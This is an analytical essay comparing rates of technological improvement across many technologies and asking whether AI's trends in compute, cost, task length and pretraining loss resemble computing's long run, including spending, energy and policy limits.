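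According to the theory of a fixed travel time, people turn every gain in speed into distance, which suggests that they want more speed than they have. Ausubel and colleagues concluded this and expected magnetically levitated trains to start taking over from about 2000. They pointed to a line planned between Hamburg and Berlin, which Germany abandoned in 2000 as too expensive. This suggests that high cost held back faster travel more than lack of demand did. Time on the ground also reduced what passengers gained for their money.

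Demand for computing power has also levelled off for some uses. A faster processor does little for someone who mainly writes letters and reads the news, and many people began keeping their computers longer. Worldwide sales of personal computers peaked at roughly 350 million in 2011 and fell to about 260 million by 2018. Spending on computation kept growing because people bought smartphones and companies built data centres. Many buyers of AI models don't need the best either. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the most capable available, while people who wanted translations mostly chose much weaker ones.

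Household budgets also limit demand for computation. According to *Demand Destruction*, a post in an investor newsletter, the surge in memory prices led forecasters to cut their estimates for 2026 computer sales from growth of 8 percent to a fall of 11 percent, and for smartphone sales from growth of 2 percent to a fall of 13 percent. The newsletter is a weak source for exact figures, but families do tend to postpone purchases when prices rise.

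No industry can keep an elasticity of demand well above one forever while its prices fall rapidly. If the price of computation halves every two years and the elasticity is 1.5, spending on computation grows by 19 percent a year. In an economy that grows by 5 percent a year, an industry that starts at half a percent of national income would take up all of it after about 43 years. Electricity use would become a problem sooner. Under the same assumptions, people buy 2.8 times as much computation every two years, so if energy efficiency doubles only every two and a half years, electricity use rises about elevenfold in a decade.

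People described demand for computation as "unbounded" afterwards, and the description can't be literally true. No one in the 1960s could have looked up the elasticity of demand, since the earliest estimate in Flamm's collection dates from 1980. Haggerty's 1964 market forecast mostly left out new uses, and in 1965 Moore had doubts about demand for very large chips.

An observer at the time could have seen that a computer could take on a new job without a new design, and that people had already described jobs that cheaper machines could do, such as recognizing faces or storing whole libraries. An airline passenger with a timetable and a watch could have worked out how little time a faster cruising speed would save. These facts favoured computing, but the observer could not have told from them whether the price elasticity of demand was 1.5 or 0.9. With an elasticity of 0.9, ten halvings of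 the price would have cut the industry's revenue in half instead of multiplying it by 32.

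## What data on many technologies say about fast and lasting improvement

Researchers have assembled cost and performance records for dozens of technologies, which allow a broader comparison than aircraft and reactors alone. They have used these records to test how far forecasters can trust past trends and to look for features associated with fast improvement.

### Costs of 66 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs, or prices where they had no costs, for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals, beer and milk. They measured improvement by the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. A change of −0.50 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.50), or 0.61, so the cost falls 39 percent a year. In the table, K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, so a higher K means a more irregular record.

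| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly log change | In percent | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Memory chips | 37 | −0.45 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | 0.22 |

The 66 technologies fall into two groups. Five improved very quickly: hard disks, transistors, memory chips, laser diodes (−0.36) and DNA sequencing (−0.84). The next fastest was polyester fibre, at −0.12. Four of the five belong to computing and communications, and the fifth, DNA sequencing, also produces information.

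Farmer and Lafond described all these records with one model, a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. If a technology has a bad year, the model doesn't expect it to catch up with the old trend line. The next year's change simply starts from the new, higher cost. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the expected squared error of a forecast is

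K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ represents the shocks still to come. The τ²/m represents the error in the estimated drift, which does more damage the further ahead the forecast reaches.

For transistors, μ is −0.50, K is 0.24 and m is 37. The forecast for ten years ahead is a log change of −5.0, so the cost falls by a factor of e^5, or 148. The expected squared error is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) = 0.73, and its square root is 0.86. Adding and subtracting twice that root gives a roughly 95 percent range, from a 27-fold to an 820-fold fall in cost.

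Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past data and comparing them with what followed. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, apparently because good years tend to follow good years. Doubling the expected squared error for transistors widens the range to between 13-fold and about 1,700-fold.

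A forecaster in Moore's position in 1965 had much less history. With m = 5 and the same values of μ and K, the range runs from less than 4-fold to about 6,000-fold. That range is almost useless for planning a factory, but even its low end exceeds the 2.7-fold fall in the cost of solar modules in an average decade. A few years of data could have shown that transistors were improving unusually fast, as long as the trend continued.

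Rates of improvement were fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If the rates had kept shifting, older data would have made the forecasts worse. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than about eleven years ahead, but few records were long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The size of a typical technology's shocks, K, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times its improvement rate, which would give 0.40 for transistors. Their actual K was 0.24, so transistor costs fell unusually steadily for their speed.

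### The technologies left out

Before running these tests, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines and American corn. Farmer and Lafond said they were interested only in technologies that improve. But they decided which ones to drop using each technology's complete record, which a forecaster halfway through that record would not have had.

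The hindcasts therefore show that trends are fairly reliable among technologies that turned out to improve. They don't show how likely a promising technology is to improve, which was the question about nuclear power in 1967.

The other 53 are not a representative sample either. Farmer and Lafond mostly used records that other researchers had already published. Nearly three quarters are chemicals and metals, and the chemical records stop around 1970 because they come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. None are aircraft. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues used almost the same data and warned that it probably has "a strong sample bias".

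A rough calculation suggests that this could matter a lot. Intercontinental travel speed had grown by 5.6 percent a year for the 58 years to 1958, and a typical technology with that growth rate has a K of about 0.06. In 1958, the method would have forecast that speed in 1978 would be three times that of the Boeing 707. Even with the squared error doubled, it would have given less than a 1 percent chance of no increase, yet ordinary airliners got no faster.

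One failure, picked because it is famous, can't refute a method that did well in thousands of tests. But people are more likely to keep and publish records of technologies that are still improving, so collections of these records probably make sudden stops look rarer than they are.

### Time or production?

Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond use, makes cost depend on time. Under Wright's law, which is older, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, found this pattern in the cost of building aeroplanes.

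In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six rules for forecasting technology costs by hindcasting 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, though its lead over Moore's law was small. Lafond and colleagues tested the two rules on 51 technologies with a different statistical model, and Wright's law was again only slightly better. Its forecasts in that test also used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

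The two rules give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, and cost is proportional to that production raised to the power ω, then cost changes at the rate ω × r. For transistors, ω is −0.849 and r is 0.582, which gives −0.494, compared with a measured change of −0.498. The table compares four products from the data of Lafond and colleagues.

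| Product | Yearly log growth of cumulative production | Fall in cost per doubling | Yearly log change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.58 | 44% | −0.50 |
| Memory chips | 0.63 | 38% | −0.45 |
| Solar modules | 0.32 | 23% | −0.12 |
| Phenol | 0.09 | 45% | −0.08 |

The cost of phenol, an industrial chemical, fell as much with each doubling of cumulative production as the cost of transistors did. But cumulative production took almost eight years to double for phenol and little more than one for transistors. If production causes costs to fall, transistors got cheaper faster mainly because demand for them grew faster, which fits the argument about elastic demand.

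Two problems weaken this comparison. Cheaper transistors also attract more buyers, so falling costs may have caused the growth in production. The records also rarely go back to the first unit produced, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production. For products that grow slowly, their correction makes the fall in cost with each doubling of production look larger.

Wartime production offers a better test of cause and effect, because governments ordered weapons whether or not they were getting cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that growing production and a separate time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) also draws on wartime evidence, and calls Moore's and Wright's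 laws the two best statistical methods so far for forecasting average global costs, but notes that some researchers strongly prefer Moore's law.

Even a constant rate of improvement may be only an approximation. Farmer and Lafond cite studies by William Nordhaus (2007) and by Nagy and others (2011), which found that computers had improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be reasonable only for spans of about 50 years or less. Improvement can speed up over the long run when one kind of machine replaces another that was improving more slowly, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The long-run curve then combines several technologies, as Stine's speed curve did.

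### Designs with fewer connections

These rules describe how fast technologies improve but don't explain why the rates differ. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) proposed in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* that a technology improves slowly if changing one of its parts forces changes in many others.

In their model, a technology consists of parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version of it. This also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it, so the costs of d parts change in all. The new costs are random, and the inventor keeps the new version only if the d parts together cost less than before.

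Suppose each part costs 0.10, and its new version is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If a part can change alone, its new version has a 10 percent chance of being cheaper. If two parts must change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.20, which has a probability of 0.20²/2, or 2 percent. For three parts, the probability is 0.30³/6, or 0.45 percent.

| Parts that change together (d) | Chance of success when each costs 0.10 | Chance when each costs 0.05 | Attempts needed to cut cost tenfold |
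|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.06% | 1,000 times as many |

Each halving of the cost makes the next success harder to find, and the effect is much stronger when more parts are connected. In the long run, cost is proportional to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(d*γ)).

The exponent γ describes how hard it is to improve a single part, and equals 1 in the example. The design complexity, d*, is the number of parts that have to change together to improve the part that is hardest to improve. If d*γ is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If d*γ is 3, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by about 20 percent, a common figure in studies of manufacturing.

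The part that is hardest to improve determines how fast total cost falls in the long run, because it makes up a growing share of that cost as the other parts get cheaper. If there is only one such part, costs barely move for long periods and then drop suddenly. If several parts are equally hard to improve, their improvements average out and progress looks smooth. The model can therefore produce both steady trends and plateaus without any change in inventors' effort.

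The idea seems plausible for reactors, where changing one system can force changes to many others. But McNerney and colleagues left the empirical test to others, and noted that γ is hard to measure independently. Inferring d*γ from the cost data can't replace that test, because an exponent fitted to past progress isn't evidence about the design that supposedly caused the progress. The figures from Lafond and colleagues imply a d*γ of about 1.2 for transistors and 2.6 for solar modules, which sounds reasonable, but only 0.35 for cars, which are obviously not simpler than transistors. (The car record measures performance instead of cost, and distance driven instead of cars built.)

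### Adding physical scaling

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, combined this account of interactions with the physics of size. They assume that inventors in every field draw on a common pool of ideas. New ideas come from combining old ones, so the pool grows exponentially, provided that inventors' total effort grows with it. Each technology then improves at the rate

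g × A / d,

where g is the growth rate of the pool and d is the number of parts that a typical change affects. A is the percentage gain in performance from a one percent change in the most important dimension of the design.

For chips, that dimension is the size of the smallest features. Under Dennard's rules, halving it raises the number of computations per second in a given volume about eightfold, so A is 3. A 10 percent reduction in feature size improves performance by 37 percent, since 1/0.9³ is 1.37. Combustion engines gain from being larger, but a 10 percent increase in size raises power per unit of volume by at most 10 percent. Blast furnaces are similar. Doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by about 60 percent, so capacity per dollar improves by 25 percent, while each side of the furnace grows by 26 percent.

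Suppose the pool of ideas grows by 12 percent a year. A chip with an A of 3 and a d of 1 would improve by 36 percent a year, and an engine with an A of 1 and a d of 3 would improve by 4 percent. These values of d are invented. According to Basnet and Magee, chips have actually improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and scaling accounts for a factor of at least three.

They also give a physical reason why chips should have fewer interactions, based on the work of engineer Daniel Whitney. Machines that carry power are hard to divide into independent parts because the components that send and receive power have to match electrically to transfer it efficiently, and because designers often make one part do several jobs to keep the machine small. Circuits that carry information are easier to separate, except when it comes to waste heat.

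The evidence for the full model is thin. Basnet and Magee say that two technologies, chips and engines, are not a rigorous test of the scaling part, and that it would take at least ten. They think their model could account for the measured rates in 28 fields, which range from 3 to 65 percent a year. If A varies by a factor of four and d by a factor of six, the fastest rate should be 24 times the slowest, and the measured ratio is about 22. But they chose 6 as the maximum for d because they judged it reasonable. They also report that a separate test with patent data supports the role of interactions. However, they describe the correlation between d and the improvement rate as positive, and their formula requires it to be negative. This may be a slip in the wording.

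Basnet and Magee argue that the amount of work in a field doesn't determine how fast it improves, and this part of their model matters more for explaining computing. They cite earlier research that found no correlation between a field's improvement rate and its number of patents. If they are right, the huge demand for chips didn't make chips improve faster than engines, which contradicts the simplest reading of the comparison with phenol.

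Patent counts are a poor measure of effort in an industry that spends billions of dollars on a single factory, so this evidence doesn't rule out that demand had an effect. Physics could also explain most of the difference in rates between chips and engines, while demand explains why chipmakers could afford to continue for so long.

### Rates estimated from patents

Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to estimate improvement rates for almost every technology, including those whose performance nobody had measured. They sorted about five million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields, using the American and international classification systems together. For example, the about 20,000 patents that fall in both the American class for internal-combustion engines and the matching international class form one field.

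They then calculated how central each field's patents were in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents run through it. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) had found that a similar measure accounted for 64 percent of the variation in measured improvement rates. Fields that build on central patents may improve faster because they can borrow more from progress elsewhere.

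Singh and colleagues used 30 technologies with measured rates to fit the formula

ln(rate) = 6.22 × X − 4.97,

where X is the average centrality of a field's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. (They also apply a correction for the scatter around the fitted line.) A field with an X of 0.5 should improve by about 15 percent a year, and one with an X of 0.6 by about 29 percent. Small differences in centrality therefore produce large differences in the predicted rate.

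According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, estimated improvement rates range from 2 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216 percent for a group of systems that exchange information dynamically. More than 80 percent of the fields improve by less than 25 percent a year. The preprint's range is slightly wider, from 1.9 to 228.8 percent, with network management software at the top. MIT News gives the predicted rate for chips as 42 percent in its text but 36.5 percent in a caption. By either figure, most of the fields that improve faster than chips are based on software and algorithms.

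As in the cost data, most technologies improve slowly and the fast ones are concentrated in computing. The highest estimates deserve much less trust than this broad pattern. The top figure of 216 percent is more than three times the fastest measured rate in Basnet and Magee's 28 fields. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely measured long-run performance in software, so the formula's highest estimates are for technologies where they are hardest to check.

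More data may not help either. Farmer and Lafond expected that adding information on production, patents and research would improve forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested a similar idea by predicting which technical capabilities would advance in a given year. One model used only four measures of each capability's past record, and another added twenty measures of the products on the market. The larger model ranked the capabilities less accurately in most of the 19 test years from 2005 to 2023, and when it gave an advance a high probability, that probability tended to be too high. The study also found no sign that some kinds of capability were consistently easier to predict. Predicting next year's advances is a different task from picking a technology that will improve for decades, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed model will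 forecast better.

### Could these methods have picked out computing in 1970?

The patent formula could not have done so in its present form. It uses patents from 1976 onward, and Singh and colleagues fitted it to improvement rates that researchers had measured over the following decades. Researchers also chose the question in hindsight. MIT News reports that Christopher Magee, who co-wrote several of these studies, began measuring rates in 2003 because he wondered how other technologies compared with Moore's law. Triulzi and colleagues checked their formula on technologies they had not used to fit it. This guards against a formula that works only for the cases it was built on, but not against the bias of choosing cases after learning which technologies had done well.

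Design complexity would have been no more useful in 1970. Someone could have diagrammed how the parts of a chip or a reactor depended on each other, but they would still have needed a value for γ, which there is still no good way to measure.

Physical scaling is a better candidate. Moore and Engelbart had already discussed how shrinking affects circuits, so an engineer in 1970 could have worked out that performance would rise with roughly the cube of the reduction in size. But this exponent, A, only describes how much performance improves with each step down in size, not how many steps are possible, which depends on how far the technology is from its physical limits. Basnet and Magee also treat A as constant, but its effective value fell from about 3 towards 2 once clock speeds stalled, because smaller features then brought more transistors but little extra speed.

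The improvement rate itself was easier to find. Licklider and Taylor noted in 1968 that computing costs were halving at least every two years. That is a yearly log change of −0.35 or faster, about three times the rate of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's slower group. The forecaster of 1958 had a much longer record for travel speed, but travel speed had grown only about as fast as the industrial chemicals improved.

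## Whether AI shares the features behind computing's long run

Most of the quantities that researchers track in artificial intelligence are improving faster than transistors did, so by rate alone AI belongs with computing. But some of the records cover only two or three years, and others measure what companies buy rather than what their technology can do. Most of the data come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI, and METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models.

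### The trends to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. The price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

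Better methods also let the same compute achieve more. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined published designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

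METR measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, with length measured by timing skilled people on them. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

| Quantity | Yearly change | Period | Doubling or halving time |
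|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | × 5 | since 2020 | 5 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | × 1.49 | since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Efficiency of training, small models | × 1.9 | 2019–2025 | 1.1 years |
| Price at fixed performance | ÷ 9 to ÷ 900 | a few years | 1 to 4 months |
| Length of software tasks | × 3.3 | 2019–2025 | 7 months |

Training compute has the best record for extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, and that rate has changed little as the group added newer models. The record also covers sixteen years, as much history as Farmer and Lafond used in their most accurate forecasts. But training compute measures how much computation companies buy to train a model, just as nuclear capacity around 1970 measured how many reactors people had built. In both cases, a long rise in purchases doesn't show that buyers can afford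 to continue.

The record of task lengths covers about seven years, but METR is running out of tasks hard enough to extend it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The doubling time is uncertain too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives it as four months, which is closer to the recent pace. Over five years, task lengths would grow 380-fold if they doubled every seven months and 33,000-fold if they doubled every four.

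The other records are too short or irregular for long forecasts. Chip performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled, though the much longer history of chips makes the average rate of improvement believable. Price declines vary a hundredfold depending on the level of performance, so a forecaster must first decide which level to follow.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability, then tested how well each forecast the later data. On three measures, progress became two to three times as fast around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. But several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well as two straight lines, and the longest test looked only twelve months ahead. The curves' forecasts for 2036 can differ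 widely.

### The break in OpenAI's loss record

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

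where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, and so on for N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of its models' pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and agree on safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR. The record covers 13 models since 2022, which OpenAI tested on its own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by 2 percent a year until February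 2026 and by 17 percent a year after that.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the record as evidence against the common view that pretraining had plateaued. That seems right, but the steep part covers about nine months, which is too short to show that the new rate will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but thinks it possible.

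In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the average over the whole record is a better guide than the steep part. At METR's rates, loss fell by about 0.09 in the four years to February 2026 and about 0.12 in the nine months after. That averages 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate instead of seven times.

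Other measures of ability didn't break from their trends in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published a similar curve for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. That difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

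### Spending and chips

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar must buy about 1.43 times as much compute as it did the year before (5 / 3.5).

| Source of growth | One year | Five years | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | × 3.5 | × 525 | 78% |
| Compute per dollar | × 1.43 | × 6 | 22% |
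| Training compute | × 5 | × 3,125 | 100% |

Compute per dollar doubles about every 1.9 years, almost exactly the rate Moore forecast in 1975 for components on a chip. AI therefore benefits from a trend like Moore's law, but that trend supplies less than a quarter of the growth in training compute. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow about 35-fold in ten years instead of nearly ten-million-fold.

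Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, world output is $120 trillion, and output grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. The middle column uses the recent growth in training costs, and the last column uses a lower estimate of that growth since 2016.

| Share of world output | Cost grows 3.5-fold a year | Cost grows 2.4-fold a year |
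|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 1% | 5.9 years | 8.6 years |
| 10% | 7.8 years | 11.4 years |

The starting cost is a guess, but it has little effect on the dates. If the largest training run already costs $3 billion, each date in the middle column comes about eleven months sooner. No company is likely to spend one percent of world output on a single model, so the present growth in spending should end by the early 2030s, and probably before.

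The supply of chips may slow the growth of training compute sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for training compute. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power will double every year. If that share were 5 percent now, it would reach 100 percent in a little over four years.

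Some of the growth in training compute comes from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs, but it says that run lengths have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, which would account for only about a fifth. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, since better chips and methods would arrive before they finished. At that growth rate, run lengths would go from three or four months to a year in three to four years.

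Transistors improved because engineers made them smaller, which also reduced the energy and material each one needed. Leading AI models have improved mostly because developers made them larger and trained them with more data and compute. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues found that ten times as much training compute reduced loss by only about 11 percent. Their scaling law is regular enough to extrapolate, as Dennard's rules for transistors were, but each further improvement costs more.

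An important exception is that once developers have built a model with a given level of ability, they learn to match it with much less input. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. This part of AI's record most resembles the benefit of shrinking transistors, because the same function comes to need fewer inputs.

### Energy, data and algorithms

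An engineer in the late 1960s could calculate that transistors used about seven million times more energy than reliable switching required. By the same rough calculation, the gates of today's transistors use no more than about 100 times that minimum, though wires and other parts of the circuit leave more room for improvement. If AI training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 100-fold in less than three years.

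Electricity supply is a nearer limit. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt. Suppose a training run now draws one gigawatt, the compute per run grows fivefold a year, and the length of a run grows 1.4-fold a year. Suppose also that energy efficiency doubles every two and a half years, or improves 1.32-fold a year, as Koomey and Naffziger found for computers after 2000. The power needed then grows by a factor of 5 / (1.4 × 1.32) = 2.7 a year. In a little over six years, a single run would draw about 490 gigawatts, as much as the entire United States uses on average.

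Data are harder to assess. In Patel and Han's tests, data accounted for more of the gain in efficiency than model design did, but developers can't collect another internet's worth of text. They increasingly train on text written by other models, and Patel and Han did not test how well that works. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of data probably matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm. Their largest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, while the largest training run in Epoch AI's records used 50 million times as many.

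Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve. Pretraining loss must have a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but the floor's value is unknown, which Pachocki lists among the problems with using loss as a safety limit. The human brain suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, whereas a one-gigawatt training run of three and a half months uses about 2.5 billion. The comparison is loose, since a brain starts with structure shaped by evolution, and thousands of copies of one trained model can work at once. It suggests a lot of room for improvement but doesn't show how to achieve it, just as the speed of light left aircraft plenty of room to get faster without showing how.

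### Who is paying

Demand for AI is already very large by the standards of early computing. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, a Xinhua report of November 2026, puts the chipmaker's quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that rate, data-centre sales come to roughly $430 billion a year, or 0.36 percent of world output. If they kept doubling every year, they would reach 1 percent of world output in about a year and a half and 10 percent in just over five years.

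OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 50 percent more than ChatGPT had a year before. At that rate, users would outnumber the world's population in less than five years, so most of the growth must eventually come from each person using more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows how far use per person could rise, reporting that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 in a working year. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and few other employers would spend so much on one person.

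Like a computer, an AI product can take on new jobs as it gets cheaper or better. But early evidence suggests that the price elasticity of demand for AI is at most 1.1, which is less encouraging than the estimates for memory chips.

Much of the money also comes from lenders instead of customers. In November 2026 Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Chipmakers also built factories before they had buyers, but a closer parallel is the fibre companies of the late 1990s, which borrowed to build for traffic that did not arrive in time. Today's data centres don't seem to sit idle as the surplus fibres did, since demand for memory has produced a shortage. But the shortage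 shows how much companies want to build, and is only indirect evidence of how much their customers will pay.

### Training runs, chips and reactors

Developers train large models far more often than utilities finish reactors. OpenAI's record lists 13 base models in under five years, or one every four or five months. An American company that began building a reactor in the 1970s might have waited ten years for its first results. A failed training run wastes money and time, but the developer can discard the model, as a chipmaker discards a bad chip.

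Small experiments are cheaper still, although their results don't always hold for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. Other techniques may work only on small models. Reactor builders had the same difficulty moving from small demonstration plants to large ones, but they needed years to find out whether their results held.

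AI training also seems fairly modular. Patel and Han found that the separate effects of better data and better designs, added together, explained 88 percent of the variation in their models' scores. A team can therefore improve one without redesigning the other. McNerney and colleagues' theory of design complexity would predict this of a technology that improves quickly. The test covered only two components and small models, so it is suggestive at best.

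The physical side of the industry looks more like power engineering. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The builder also has to find land, electricity and local consent for each one. But each data centre contains hundreds of thousands of identical, mass-produced chips, so builders still learn much faster than reactor companies did.

### Votes and proposals to slow down

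On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

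Early computing met no comparable resistance. Chip factories used water and chemicals, but few people voted on them. Local refusals to host data centers do less damage than the national rules that regulators imposed on reactors after Three Mile Island, because a company can build in another town or country. But these refusals matter more if compute is to keep growing fivefold a year, which requires many more sites and power lines.

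Some of the pressure to slow down comes from the industry itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also delayed his company's next pretraining run by at least six weeks. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

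These proposals would affect the trend differently. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a single six-week delay leaves a developer with about 17 percent less of it on a given date, and a 90-day delay leaves about a third less. After either delay, growth continues at the same rate as before. Only a lasting ban or a limit on some measured quantity would change that rate.

Pachocki proposed such a limit, under which developers would not train models below an agreed loss until they could monitor them better. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined freely available models and found that ability at a given loss still rose about half as fast as the overall trend. If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that developers would put more effort into reinforcement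 learning. Similarly, when chip designers could no longer raise clock speeds, they added processors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome the limit but think that developers could game it and that other proposals would work better.

A serious accident could have a much larger effect. One failure can change the rules for every company in an industry, as happened with nuclear power. This risk barely existed for transistors, but AI developers face it because they all sell general-purpose systems that the public may not tell apart.

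### AI that helps to build AI

Computers have long helped engineers design better computers. Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor by hand, which would be impossible for a chip with 50 billion transistors. Design programs now place the transistors, route the wires and check the result, and they run on chips that earlier versions of the programs helped produce. Even with this feedback, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years rather than faster. Better tools and much larger budgets seem to have roughly offset the growing difficulty of the work.

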